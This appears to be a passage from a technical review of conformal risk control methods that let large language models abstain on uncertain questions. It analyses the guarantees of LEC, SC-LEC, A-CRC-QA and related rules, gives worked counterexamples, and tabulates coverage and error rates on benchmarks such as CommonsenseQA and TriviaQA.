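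A valid guarantee must therefore assume something about the score, allow a stated probability of failure, hold only in the limit of large samples, or control a different quantity.

### Four bands of scores

The counterexample that Wang and colleagues analyse in most detail uses a score that ranks answers well, and some thresholds meet the target, whereas a useless score might seem an unfair test because no threshold could meet it. Scores in the counterexample are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the band a score falls in determines whether the answer is right.

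| Scores | Share of questions | Answers | True error rate with the threshold at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 10% | all right | 0% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 10% | all wrong | 50% |
| 0.20 to 0.60 | 40% | all right | 17% |
| 0.60 to 1 | 40% | all wrong | 50% |

The AUROC is 0.84, higher than that of any score Lin and Dong tested on real benchmarks. With a 20 per cent target, thresholds up to 0.125 and from 0.50 to 0.625 are safe.

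With 25 calibration answers, LEC's rule finds a passing threshold in 46 per cent of calibration sets and answers 26 per cent of questions on average. The average error rate among accepted answers is about 20.80 per cent. Wang and colleagues calculated this figure without sampling error by working out the rule's choice for each of the 3,276 ways 25 answers can fall into four bands and adding up the results in exact fractions. A separate simulation of 500,000 calibration sets gave a consistent result, with a 99 per cent interval of 20.5 to 21.1 per cent.

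One calibration set shows how the excess arises. The expected numbers of answers in the four bands are 2.5, 2.5, 10 and 10, which would give a sum of −0.5 at a score of 0.60, too high to pass. Suppose chance produces 3, 1, 10 and 11 instead. The sum at 0.60 is then −1.8, because the second band has fewer wrong answers than expected. This leaves room for one more wrong answer, which brings the sum to exactly −1, so the rule raises the threshold to the first answer in the top band. That answer has an average score of about 0.63, where the true error rate is 21 per cent. The rule tends to answer when the calibration set looks better than the population, and it then uses the apparent room for error to accept more answers.

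LEC's formula, taken literally, can select a worse threshold than its algorithm does. The algorithm checks only the observed scores, whereas the formula defines t̂ as the supremum, or upper limit, of the passing thresholds. That supremum is usually the next observed score, which may not itself pass. Wang and colleagues calculate that using it gives an average error rate of about 25.0 per cent.

They note that the example refutes the theorem for the published rule, but that the equivalence between the ratio and the linear form still holds and the rule may meet its target on many other distributions. They found the example by searching 33 combinations of distribution and sample size, so it doesn't show how often the rule fails. An excess of 0.8 percentage points with 25 labelled answers is small. The practical concern is greater when the target is barely feasible or infeasible, as with the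 useless score.

### Measuring how much one answer moves the threshold

A proof can still use the same comparison of real and imaginary thresholds if it accounts for the difference between them. Angelopoulos takes this approach in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), and Wang and colleagues build on it.

Imagine applying the rule to all n + 1 answers, including the new one. At the resulting threshold, all the answers are on an equal footing, so the new answer's expected loss equals the expected average. Whenever a threshold passes LEC's test, that average is at most −1/(n + 1). The amount by which the expected average is below zero is the *reserve*. In practice the rule has to work without the new answer, which may shift the threshold. The resulting change in the new answer's expected loss is the *stability gap*. Under exchangeability,

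expected linear loss = stability gap − reserve

Leaving out an answer tends to raise the loss on that answer. If the answer is wrong, the rule has one fewer error to count, so it may loosen the threshold and accept the answer. If it is right, the rule has one fewer correct answer to count, so it may tighten the threshold and reject the answer. The gap is therefore often positive, though it need not be. In the four-band example the gap is 0.0248, which exceeds the reserve of 0.0227 by 0.0021. This excess is the linear loss that corresponds to the error rate of 20.80 per cent.

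According to Wang and colleagues, Angelopoulos proves that the expected loss is at most the target plus β, an allowance for this instability. For selective classification, he also bounds β using the number of ranks the threshold crosses when one answer is removed. He explores estimating β by resampling the data, but gives no general finite-sample guarantee for the estimate.

An allowance that looks small can matter a great deal when coverage is low. If the expected linear loss is at most β, dividing by coverage gives

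average error rate ≤ α + β / coverage

With β = 0.01 and a coverage of 25 per cent, a 10 per cent target becomes a bound of 14 per cent. Angelopoulos states a result for selective accuracy in which the allowance is only β, but Wang and colleagues note that their conversion does not by itself imply that result. Keeping the error rate at α requires a reserve at least as large as the gap.

When the search is unrestricted, it is difficult to prove that the gap is no larger than the reserve. If several separate ranges of thresholds nearly pass, removing one answer can move the chosen threshold from one range to another, many ranks away. Wang and colleagues simulated LEC's rule with 50 calibration answers and a score whose error rate rises and falls across five bands. The estimated gap was 0.025 and the reserve 0.032, so the rule met its target in this simulation, but their bound on the gap was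 0.089, far too large to prove that it would.

### SC-LEC's certified threshold and limited search

SC-LEC avoids the long jumps by starting from a threshold that is already known to be safe and searching only a short distance beyond it. Wang and colleagues call the starting point the *anchor*. Its *margin*, η, measures how much unused error allowance it has:

η = coverage × (α − true error rate)

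At a 20 per cent target, an anchor that answers half the questions with a 4 per cent error rate has a margin of 0.08, while one that answers 5 per cent of questions with no errors has a margin of only 0.01.

SC-LEC needs three separate samples. The first supplies a list of candidate thresholds, 20 in the experiments, and needs no labels. SC-LEC uses the second, a labelled certification sample, to compute a lower confidence bound on the margin for each candidate, dividing δ among the candidates as in the Bonferroni correction. In the main version, the candidate with the largest certified margin becomes the anchor, and if no margin is certifiably positive, the system abstains. SC-LEC then runs the final search on the third sample, the calibration set of n labelled answers.

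Before looking at the calibration set, SC-LEC fixes h, the number of further calibration scores it may consider above the anchor. In the simpler of its two versions, SC-D (for direct), h is the largest whole number, up to n, that satisfies

(1 − α) h ≤ (n + 1) η (1 − q)

Here q bounds the probability that the anchor fails on the calibration set. The rule then checks the anchor and the next h scores, and takes the largest of these thresholds whose linear losses sum to at most 0. If none passes, it abstains.

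The condition on h comes from assuming the worst case, in which every extra answer is wrong. The extended search can accept a new answer only if it ranks among the first h answers above the anchor. All n + 1 answers are equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of this is at most h/(n + 1). In the worst case, the extra answers therefore add at most (1 − α)h/(n + 1) to the expected loss. The anchor contributes at most −η(1 − q), which is enough to offset that increase. Because the proof allows every extra answer to be wrong, it doesn't need to assume that error rates rise steadily with the score.

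On one split of CommonsenseQA, with Qwen2.5-32B and a 20 per cent error target, the certified margin was about 0.081 and the calibration set had 2,738 answers. The formula gives h = 275, so the search could extend over about a tenth of the calibration set.

The other version, SC-S, is based on the stability gap and requires the calibration sum to be below zero by a preset buffer. In the same example, the buffer is about 154, and SC-S allows a search of only 190 scores. When the two versions share an anchor and the target is no higher than one third, SC-D accepts every answer that SC-S accepts. SC-S is of interest mainly because it shows how the reserve and the gap lead to a usable rule.

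The search can extend only as far as the anchor's margin allows. Wang and colleagues simulated a score for which the safest half of the questions had a constant error rate and the rest fell into bands of high and low error. They used a 20 per cent target, 3,000 certification answers and 1,000 calibration answers. SC-D answered 56 per cent of questions when the safe half's error rate was 2 per cent, and 51 per cent when it was 10 per cent. At 19 per cent, the safe half still met the target, but its margin was too small to certify, so the system never answered. In each setting, none of the 200 designs had an error rate above the target when averaged over calibration sets.

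In the four-band example, SC-D accepts only the first band, even when Wang and colleagues give it the anchor's true margin, because 25 calibration answers are too few to justify accepting more. It therefore answers 10 per cent of questions, with no errors, while LEC answers 26 per cent. When Wang and colleagues certified the margin from data instead, they used 3,000 further labels.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the first two samples, SC-LEC either abstains or selects an anchor and search range whose error rate, averaged over calibration sets and future questions, is at most α. The threshold chosen from a single calibration set may still have an error rate above α. As with confidence-bound rules, when SC-LEC does not abstain, the probability that its anchor and search range miss the average target can exceed δ.

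SC-LEC repairs the theory but offers little practical reason to choose average control. It requires a labelled sample and a correction for the number of candidates, and with the same two things a Bonferroni rule with Clopper–Pearson bounds can certify the actual threshold. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the Bonferroni rule may be preferable for a fixed deployment, and in most of their benchmark settings it let the model answer more questions than SC-D did.

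### A-CRC-QA's large-sample guarantee

Lin and Dong use the same linear loss in A-CRC-QA, which they released in August 2026, but claim control only as the calibration set grows without limit. They sort the calibration answers from lowest to highest uncertainty and compute the running average loss

C_k = (1/n) × sum of (wrong − α) over the first k answers

The printed rule accepts the first k answers, for the largest k such that

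max(C₁, …, C_k) + (1 − α)/(n + 1) ≤ 0

They call taking the maximum "monotonization." It lets a threshold pass only if every stricter threshold also passes, so the rule can't choose an isolated threshold far up the list that passes only on its own. The added term is a small correction that vanishes as n grows.

The theorem assumes independent questions. With enough calibration data, the observed loss curve is close to the true one at every threshold at once, so a threshold that passes on the calibration set has a true expected loss at most slightly above zero. To bound the error rate, Lin and Dong also need coverage not to shrink to zero. That condition fails for the useless score. As the calibration set grows, the share of questions answered shrinks, but LEC's rule still finds a passing threshold about 11 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of accepted answers are still wrong. Lin and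 Dong state that their result is not a finite-sample guarantee and does not guarantee anything about individual thresholds.

The printed rule has a more basic problem, which is that it can hardly ever accept anything. The maximum includes C₁, the loss from the first answer alone, and C₁ is never below −α/n. For the rule to accept even one answer, α/n must be at least (1 − α)/(n + 1), which requires

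α ≥ n / (2n + 1)

That is just under one half. With a 15 per cent target and 1,000 calibration answers, C₁ is at best −0.00015 and the correction is 0.00085, so their sum is positive and every threshold fails. For any target below one half and a score without ties, the rule abstains on everything once the calibration set is large enough, which leaves no accepted answers for the theorem's claim about the error rate to apply to.

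Tied scores can let the rule start, because Lin and Dong process equal scores as one block. At a 15 per cent target, the rule can start if at least six answers share the lowest score and all are right. Semantic entropy from ten samples often produces such a block at 0. Option entropy and one minus the top option probability normally vary continuously, so ties should be rare, yet Lin and Dong report that the method answered 51 to 62 per cent of MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, with these two scores. Rounding might explain this result. In the data that Wang and colleagues used for SC-LEC, rounding option entropy to 12 decimal places gave as many as 1,507 of 10,956 CommonsenseQA answers the same score for one model. Lin and Dong mention no rounding, so their code may well have used a different rule from the one in the paper.

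Their comparison of variants raises another doubt. One variant drops the monotonization and takes the largest threshold that satisfies the corrected condition. With a 15 per cent target and 1,000 calibration answers, it requires the sum of (wrong − α) to be at most −0.85. LEC's rule, which they also tested, requires −1. One right answer changes the sum by about the difference between these limits, so the two rules should choose almost the same thresholds. The table gives their reported results for both rules and for the largest threshold whose observed error is within the target, with no correction, averaged over two models. CoQA is a benchmark of conversational questions about a passage.

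| Rule | Sum must be at most | CoQA coverage | CoQA violation rate | MedMCQA coverage | MedMCQA violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 58.6% | 64% | 64.3% | 68.5% |
| A-CRC-QA without monotonization | −0.85 | 55.7% | 65% | 69.4% | 72% |
| LEC | −1 | 49.5% | 25.5% | 62.0% | 19% |

The last two rows should nearly agree, but their violation rates differ by 39.5 and 53 percentage points. On MedMCQA, the corrected variant also reportedly accepts five percentage points more of the answers than the rule with no correction. It can't accept more on the same splits, because any threshold that passes at −0.85 also passes at 0.

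A third variant replaces each answer's loss with the highest value it takes at the current threshold or any stricter one. This makes the loss monotone, so the finite-sample theorem applies. But a right answer can no longer have a loss below 0, because a strict enough threshold rejects it and gives it a loss of 0. Because no loss is negative and the correction is positive, no threshold can pass unless the list of candidates begins with a block of ties that every candidate accepts. Lin and Dong report 12.8 per cent coverage on CoQA and 18.9 per cent on MedMCQA for this variant.

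Monotonization may still be sound despite these discrepancies. Starting the running maximum at a preset minimum coverage, say 10 per cent of questions, would avoid the problem with the first answer and leave the large-sample argument intact. But the reported results are inconsistent with the printed rule, so the experiments are weak evidence about A-CRC-QA or how it compares with LEC until someone reproduces them from working code.

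### Controlling errors in a selected batch

Conformal alignment controls a different average. Gui, Jin and Ren introduced it in 2024 to decide which of a model's outputs to trust. It processes new answers in batches. For each new answer, it counts the wrong calibration answers with an equal or lower uncertainty score, adds one and divides by n + 1. The result is a conformal p-value, which is small when few wrong calibration answers scored as low as the new one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value in a batch of m answers is at most αr/m, and accepts the r answers with the smallest p-values.

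The guarantee applies to the share of wrong answers among those accepted in a batch, averaged over batches. If the procedure accepts nothing in a batch, the share is zero. This average is the false discovery rate as strictly defined. In the SC-LEC paper, Wang and colleagues distinguish this rate, which is the expected value of a fraction, from their own target, which is a ratio of two expected values.

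Counting batches with no accepted answers as zero error allows a finite-sample guarantee without assuming that the score is informative. With the useless score, 40 per cent of accepted answers would still be wrong, but most batches would have no accepted answers, and counting those as zero would bring the average error rate across batches to 20 per cent or below.

The false discovery rate and the accepted-answer error rate differ most when questions arrive one at a time. In a batch of one, the false discovery rate is the probability that the answer is both accepted and wrong. A system that answers half of all questions and gets a fifth of those wrong meets a 10 per cent target by this measure, although its accepted-answer error rate is 20 per cent. The two rates are nearly equal in large batches from which the procedure reliably accepts many answers.

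## What the proofs imply when the score is replaced

The proofs assume very little about how an estimator computes its uncertainty score, but each concerns thresholds on a single score. The effect of replacing the score therefore depends on whether someone sets a new threshold and how they picked the new score.

Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and the target error rate is 10 per cent. Uncertainty scores A and B rank the same answers differently, and a third score is a random number. The table counts the wrong answers among those with the lowest scores. The counts are population values, meaning exact shares of an unlimited supply of questions, with no sampling error.

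| Answers accepted, lowest scores first | Wrong under score A | Wrong under score B | Wrong under a random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 (4%) | 10 (5%) | 60 (30%) |
| 350 | 20 (6%) | 35 (10%) | 105 (30%) |
| 600 | 60 (10%) | 95 (16%) | 180 (30%) |
| 700 | 105 (15%) | 126 (18%) | 210 (30%) |
| 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |

The system can accept up to 600 answers with score A and up to 350 with score B while still meeting the target. Coverage is 60 per cent with A and 35 per cent with B, and power is 77 per cent with A and 45 per cent with B. With the random score, every threshold gives 30 per cent error, so the system has to abstain on everything to meet the target.

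### A new score with a new threshold

Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee from a list of scores, each paired with a right-or-wrong label. At a fixed threshold, the score only determines which answers are accepted, so the binomial argument holds whatever the score measures. A rule that properly corrects for searching over thresholds therefore has the same guarantee with A, B or the random score.

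The random score almost always leads to abstention. At δ = 0.05, a threshold needs at least 29 accepted calibration answers to pass. If 30 per cent of answers are wrong, 29 in a row will all be correct about 3 times in 100,000. LEC's rule for average control lacks this protection, as the earlier example of a useless score showed.

The new score must be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels. It can be random, as semantic entropy is, provided the estimator draws its samples the same way for every question. But if the estimator rescales each score by the highest and lowest scores in its batch, the score-label pairs are no longer independent, and the binomial argument fails.

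The candidate thresholds also have to suit the new scale. Option entropy runs from 0 to 1, while mean token negative log-likelihood has no upper limit. An evenly spaced grid made for entropy may have few useful thresholds for negative log-likelihood. The guarantee would still hold, but coverage could be poor. Taking the candidates from ranks, or from quantiles of a separate sample, avoids the problem.

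With a real calibration set, the threshold must also leave a margin for chance. With 600 accepted calibration answers, the Clopper–Pearson test of a single threshold at δ = 0.05 allows 47 errors, or 7.8 per cent. With 350 it allows 25, or 7.1 per cent. The model would therefore answer somewhat fewer questions with either score than the table shows, and B needs the larger margin because it accepts fewer answers.

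When no threshold passes, Dong and Shinnou attribute this to the model and the score rather than the calibration procedure. That is right for the random score, but a good score can also have no passing threshold if the calibration set is too small.

Recalibration needs no new labels if only the estimator has changed. The model's answers and their grades stay the same, so recalibrating only requires computing the new score for each calibration question and rerunning the threshold rule.

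### Replacements that preserve the order

Some replacements change the scores' values but not their ranking. If a strictly increasing function turns the old score into the new one, applying the same function to the threshold gives the same decisions.

Scores with different names can rank answers identically. Salem and colleagues report identical results on multiple-choice questions for the negative log-likelihood of the chosen option and two other scores, because all three are the same quantity when the answer is a single option. A comparison that lists them separately tests only one ranking.

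In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) apply the same reasoning to methods that turn raw scores into better probability estimates. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images, temperature scaling made classifiers' confidence more accurate but hardly improved selection. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the predictions, improved selection the most.

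Temperature scaling can slightly change how answers rank by top probability. It divides a model's raw option scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the probabilities are 0.76, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08 for one question and 0.70, 0.30, 0 and 0 for another, so the first answer ranks higher. At T = 2, the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.60, and the second ranks higher. This reversal can't happen when every question has only two options, because the top probability then depends only on the gap between the two raw scores.

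Dividing option entropy by log K doesn't change the order of the answers if every question has the same number of options, K, but it can reorder them if that number varies. For example, an entropy of 0.90 over four options becomes 0.65, while an entropy of 0.80 over three becomes 0.73.

A function that merges different scores can reduce coverage even though it never reverses a pair. Suppose a coarser version of score A gives the answers ranked 501 to 700 the same value. The threshold must then accept either 500 answers or 700, and accepting 700 gives 15 per cent error, so coverage drops from 60 to 50 per cent. Breaking the tie at random would recover only about 29 of the 100 lost answers, because errors are common in the merged group. (This assumes that errors are spread evenly between one row of the table and the next.)

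Very fine rounding does little harm. In their SC-LEC experiments, Wang and colleagues broke ties at random and found that rounding scores to 12 decimal places changed coverage and error rates by at most 0.008 percentage points.

### What determines coverage

Coverage depends on how many answers the system can accept, starting from the lowest score, before the error rate exceeds the target. With a 10 per cent target, the system can accept 600 answers using score A, of which 540 are right and 60 are wrong. Errors come earlier in score B's ranking, so the system can accept only 350 answers, of which 315 are right and 35 are wrong.

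The order of the answers beyond that point affects the AUROC but often not the coverage. If errors are spread evenly between the rows of the table, A has an AUROC of 0.82 and B has 0.76. Moving all the right answers to the front of B's last 300 would raise its AUROC to 0.81 but leave its coverage at 35 per cent, because those 126 right answers are too few to offset the 126 errors among the first 700.

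The AUROC also does not reflect the base error rate. Wang and colleagues tested four open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and measured AUROCs of roughly 0.79 to 0.85 on both CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA. The models got 16 to 22 per cent of CommonsenseQA questions wrong and 39 to 55 per cent of TriviaQA questions. At a 20 per cent target, the SC-D method of Wang and colleagues answered 61 to 78 per cent of CommonsenseQA questions but only 0.4 to 39 per cent of TriviaQA questions.

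### The least a system must abstain

Even a perfect score can't avoid abstention if the base error rate is above the target. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a lower bound. Let μ be the base error rate and c the coverage. If the accepted-answer error rate is at most α, accepted errors make up at most αc of all questions. Rejected errors make up at most 1 − c, which would mean that every rejected answer was wrong. So

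μ ≤ αc + (1 − c)

which rearranges to

share abstained = 1 − c ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

In the example the bound is 0.20/0.90, or 22 per cent. A perfect score would accept all 700 right answers and 77 wrong ones, for a coverage of just under 78 per cent. Rabanser and Papernot express an equivalent limit as the highest accuracy possible at each level of coverage.

The proof requires only that the actual error rate on accepted answers is within the target and that both error rates refer to the same population of questions. It doesn't assume exchangeability or any particular kind of score, so the bound holds however much calibration improves. If μ is at or below α, the system can answer every question.

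Kotte also covers grading with partial credit, where each answer has a loss between 0 and a maximum M. The bound is then (μ − α)/(M − α), which is higher when M is below 1, because rejecting an answer can remove a loss of at most M. This made no difference in Kotte's tests, since M was 1 on every task where the base error was above the target.

In practice μ is an estimate, so Kotte subtracts a margin from the bound to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 labelled questions, a 10 per cent target and δ = 0.10, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points, which would lower the example's 22 per cent to about 18 per cent.

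For a 10 per cent error target on TriviaQA, Kotte calculates that the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 must abstain on at least 50 per cent of questions, and the 72-billion-parameter version on at least 19 per cent. On NQ Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, the figures are 82 and 67 per cent. A team can calculate this minimum before choosing an estimator, and may find that it needs a better model more than a better score.

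A score's ranking determines how far actual abstention is above the minimum. Kotte calls this excess the ordering gap. Score A abstains on 40 per cent of questions, 18 percentage points above the minimum, and score B on 65 per cent, 43 points above it. The random score abstains on everything. (For losses with partial credit, there is also a gap that no reordering can close, because some rejected answers have losses below the maximum.)

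### Choosing the best of several scores

A team might calibrate five scores on the same questions and keep the one with the highest coverage. Each score's guarantee allows up to a 5 per cent chance that its threshold lets the error rate exceed the target. If these failures were independent, the chance of at least one among the five would be up to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 per cent. Scores computed for the same answers are rarely independent, but the chance can't exceed 25 per cent, the sum of the five.

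Selecting for coverage makes the team more likely to keep a bad threshold, because a threshold that passes by luck usually accepts more answers than it should and so looks better than the others. In the worst case, all five scores are random and the model's error rate is just above a 10 per cent target. If the team tests the 29 lowest-scoring answers under each score, each score passes 4.7 per cent of the time, and at least one of the five passes about 21 per cent of the time. The team keeps that score because the model abstains under the others, and the true error rate exceeds the target.

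Published comparisons involve the same kind of choice. Wang and colleagues state that their δ of 0.05 applies separately to each combination of model, score and target. Their main results cover 60 combinations, so the guarantee would allow three failures on average. A reader who picks the best-looking combination can't assume a 5 per cent failure rate for it.

One remedy is to divide δ by the number of scores. With five scores, each is tested at 0.01, and the number of error-free answers needed to certify a 5 per cent target rises from 59 to 90 for a single threshold. With 20 candidate thresholds per score, the number rises from 117 to 149. This is the Bonferroni correction applied to pairs of scores and thresholds. The team can then keep whichever passing pair has the highest coverage, by the theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues.

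The other remedy is to choose the score on one part of the labelled data and calibrate it on the rest with the full δ, which leaves a smaller calibration set. Under Hoeffding's bound with one threshold for each score, dividing δ = 0.05 by five widens the margin as much as losing 35 per cent of the accepted calibration answers. Setting aside a fifth of the labels for selection would therefore widen the margin less than dividing δ, and setting aside half would widen it more. However, a small selection set may lead to a worse choice of score.

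The same problem arises with prediction sets, which are sets of candidate answers meant to include the right one with a chosen probability. If someone picks the score that gives the smallest sets and uses the same data to calibrate them, the sets can include the right answer less often than intended. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, quote a bound by Yang and Kuchibhotla on this shortfall. For five scores, 1,000 calibration examples and a 90 per cent target, it guarantees only that the sets include the right answer at least 85.6 per cent of the time. Liang and colleagues restore the full guarantee without splitting the data by treating the new example in the same way as the calibration examples when choosing the score.

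*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) also concerns prediction sets. It puts different scores on a common scale by converting them to ranks, then recalibrates after the selection. The rule for choosing among the scores must still be independent of the calibration data, given the new question. Neither result directly bounds the error rate among accepted answers.

*Optimized Conformal Selection* (2024) comes closer to selective answering. Like conformal alignment, it controls the strict false discovery rate in batches, but it does so even when the score was chosen using the labelled data, though it doesn't certify a fixed threshold.

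### Scores trained on labels

Some estimators learn from graded answers, for instance by fitting a classifier that predicts errors. Their training data must be separate from the calibration set. Suppose a classifier memorises 1,000 calibration questions and gives a score of 0 to the 700 right answers and 1 to the 300 wrong ones. The 700 accepted answers then contain no errors, which gives a Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.4 per cent on the error rate. If the classifier has learned nothing that applies to new questions, 30 per cent of the new answers it accepts will be wrong.

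Kotte proves that the guarantee holds for a learned combination of scores if the function that combines them is fixed independently of the calibration sample. Kotte fits the weights by logistic regression on separate labelled questions, then calibrates the combined score like any other. *Optimized Conformal Selection* includes a procedure that trains the score on all the labelled data, but its guarantee is again for the false discovery rate in batches.

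### An old threshold on a new score

A threshold certified for one score has no guarantee with another. The original bound applies to the answers that passed the threshold under the old score, and different answers may pass under the new one.

Suppose score A reaches its limit of 600 answers at a cut-off of 0.40, and the same cut-off on score B accepts 700. Of those 700 answers, 126 are wrong, an error rate of 18 per cent, which is nearly twice the target. Without labels, the change might look like an improvement, because coverage has risen from 60 to 70 per cent. If B were scaled differently, a cut-off of 0.40 might accept only the 200 answers with the lowest B scores, which have a 5 per cent error rate, but the system would then meet the target only by luck.

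Keeping the same coverage instead of the same threshold works only if the new score ranks the answers in the same order as the old one. It doesn't solve the problem for B, because the 600 answers with the lowest B scores include 95 errors, or 16 per cent.

If only the estimator has changed, a team can use unlabelled questions to put a rough limit on how much the error rate has risen. It runs both versions on the questions and counts how often their decisions differ. Suppose the new version accepts 590 of the 600 answers that A accepted, plus 10 others. In the worst case, it has dropped 10 right answers and added 10 wrong ones, so errors rise from 60 to 70 out of 600, or 11.7 per cent. When the two versions disagree often, this limit is too loose to be useful.

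Changing only the number of samples can change which answers a cut-off accepts. With ten samples and natural logarithms, semantic entropy is 0.33 if one sample differs in meaning from the rest and at least 0.50 if two do, so a cut-off of 0.40 allows one sample to differ. With five samples, one differing sample already gives 0.50, so the same cut-off accepts an answer only if all five have the same meaning.

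With five samples instead of ten, the same cut-off rejects more of the consistent answers and accepts more of the inconsistent ones. If each sample has a 95 per cent chance of expressing the model's most common meaning, the cut-off accepts the answer 91 per cent of the time with ten samples and 77 per cent with five. If the chance is only 60 per cent, those figures are 4.6 per cent and 7.8 per cent. If inconsistent answers are wrong more often, the error rate among accepted answers rises even though the threshold is unchanged.

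## Benchmark experiments across target risk levels

These benchmark experiments keep the uncertainty score fixed and vary the target error rate. They show how many answers a system withholds to meet each target and how close its error rate comes to that target. Most of the figures below come from four papers with overlapping authors. Zhiyuan Wang led two of them, and Sijin Dong co-wrote the other two.

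### One pool of questions, split many times

The researchers run a model on a pool of labelled questions and store the score and grade of every answer. They divide the pool at random, set a threshold for each target on the calibration part, and measure coverage and error on the test part. They then repeat the process with new random splits of the same answers and scores. Wang and colleagues use 500 splits in *LEC*, and the other three papers use 100.

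This design measures a rule's average behaviour on that pool. It doesn't show how the rule behaves on other kinds of question, because random division makes the calibration and test questions alike. The 100 splits also aren't independent datasets, because they share many questions. In the SC-LEC paper, Wang and colleagues drew each CommonsenseQA test set of 3,288 questions from a pool of 10,955, so the average question appeared in 30 test sets. They warn that their intervals describe variation between splits of a fixed pool, not the probability that a guarantee fails in a wider population.

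The *violation rate*, the share of splits in which the measured test error exceeds α, doesn't give that probability either. The test set has its own sampling error, so the measured error will often be just above the target when the true error rate is just below it. If a threshold barely passes a Clopper–Pearson test at δ = 0.05 and accepts as many test answers as calibration answers, then by a normal approximation the test error will exceed the target in about 12 per cent of splits, even though the bound fails only 5 per cent of the time.

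Dong and Shinnou split their data in half, and their results fit this estimate. With a 10 per cent target on CommonsenseQA, their Clopper–Pearson thresholds gave Qwen2.5-7B an average test error of 9.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. If the errors are normally distributed across splits, about 13 per cent of splits exceeded the target, but they don't report the actual count.

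### Coverage and error at each target

The SC-LEC paper has the most complete comparison of rules. The table gives its results for Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA, with option entropy as the uncertainty score. Each cell shows coverage, followed by the error rate among accepted answers. The model's base error rate is 19.6 per cent.

| Target | LEC, 2,738 labels | Learn then Test, 2,738 labels | Learn then Test, 6,572 labels | SC-D, 6,572 labels |
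|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56.33% / 5.01% | 44.01% / 3.06% | 48.49% / 3.60% | 11.45% / 1.91% |
| 10% | 73.59% / 10.00% | 64.72% / 7.31% | 66.96% / 7.99% | 49.28% / 3.73% |
| 15% | 87.54% / 14.89% | 79.64% / 12.12% | 81.49% / 12.75% | 59.58% / 5.85% |
| 20% | 99.77% / 19.43% | 93.02% / 16.88% | 94.90% / 17.50% | 67.23% / 8.03% |
| 30% | 99.96% / 19.53% | 99.90% / 19.49% | 99.90% / 19.49% | 87.58% / 14.96% |

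The methods in the columns have different guarantees. Learn then Test, which here uses exact binomial tests on 20 candidate thresholds with a Bonferroni correction, controls the error rate with high probability. SC-D controls it on average, and LEC has no valid finite-sample guarantee.

At the 10 per cent target, LEC gives about 66 right answers and 7 wrong ones for every 100 questions. Learn then Test with the same labels gives 60 right and 5 wrong, and SC-D gives 47 right and 2 wrong. About 30 per cent of LEC's extra answers over Learn then Test are wrong, which is three times the target. The target applies to all accepted answers together, so the least certain ones can be wrong much more often than the average. Wang and colleagues measured the same effect for SC-D with Qwen2.5-32B at a 20 per cent target. Searching beyond the anchor added 10.28 answers per 100 questions, and 23 per cent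 of these were wrong, but the overall error rate rose only from 5.4 to 7.8 per cent.

Learn then Test stays below the target partly because of its safety margin. With about 1,770 accepted calibration answers and 20 candidate thresholds, a threshold passes a 10 per cent target only if its observed error rate is at most about 8.0 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from having only 20 candidates, since the next looser one may exceed that limit.

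SC-D's coverage is low for a different reason. It starts its search from the anchor with the largest certified margin, which is usually well below the loosest safe threshold, and the search is too limited to reach that threshold. Starting from the loosest candidate that passes certification raises SC-D's coverage from 67 to 93 per cent at the 20 per cent target, about the same as Learn then Test.

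Across three benchmarks, four models and five targets, Learn then Test had higher coverage than SC-D in 51 of 60 configurations, even with the smaller set of labels. In three others, both rules had zero coverage. In the remaining six, all on ARC-Challenge, both had coverage above 99 per cent.

### How often LEC exceeds its target

LEC's error rate was above the target in 21 of the 60 configurations. In another 24, LEC answered more than 99 per cent of questions, so the target hardly constrained it. The other 36 configurations tested the rule, and LEC's error rate was above the target in more than half of them.

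Of these 21 excesses, 18 are at most 0.31 percentage points. Small excesses are expected because the rule accepts answers until the observed error rate almost reaches the target, so chance puts the test error slightly above the target in some configurations and slightly below it in others.

The three larger excesses are all on TriviaQA at a 5 per cent target, where low-error thresholds were hard to find.

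| Model | LEC coverage | LEC error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.58% | 7.33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.85% | 6.51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.43% | 6.25% |

Learn then Test accepted no answers from these three models at this target. LEC accepts answers when a calibration set happens to look good enough, and the useless-score example exposed this weakness in its proof. Wang and colleagues also calculated intervals for the variation between splits, and four of the 21, all on TriviaQA, lay wholly above the target.

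In the original *LEC* paper, by contrast, Wang and colleagues report average errors below the target at every feasible level, such as 4.97 per cent for OpenChat-3.5 at a 5 per cent target on CommonsenseQA. The two papers use different models and prompts, and they also calculate average error differently. The earlier paper averages the error rates of individual splits, while the later one divides all wrong accepted answers by all accepted answers. The later method is closer to the ratio in the theorem because it gives more weight to splits with more accepted answers.

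### Power with semantic entropy

The *LEC* paper also compares rules by power. The next table gives its TriviaQA results, with semantic entropy computed from ten samples. The base error rates come from Dong and Shinnou, who used the same score and similarity cutoff, and the same models except the 70-billion-parameter one.

| Model | Base error rate | Clopper–Pearson, 5% target | LEC, 5% target | Clopper–Pearson, 10% target | LEC, 10% target |
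|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | none | none | 56.9% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 52.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39.1% | 48.9% | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 66.8% | 72.3% | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 56.0% | 65.5% | 89.4% | 93.4% |
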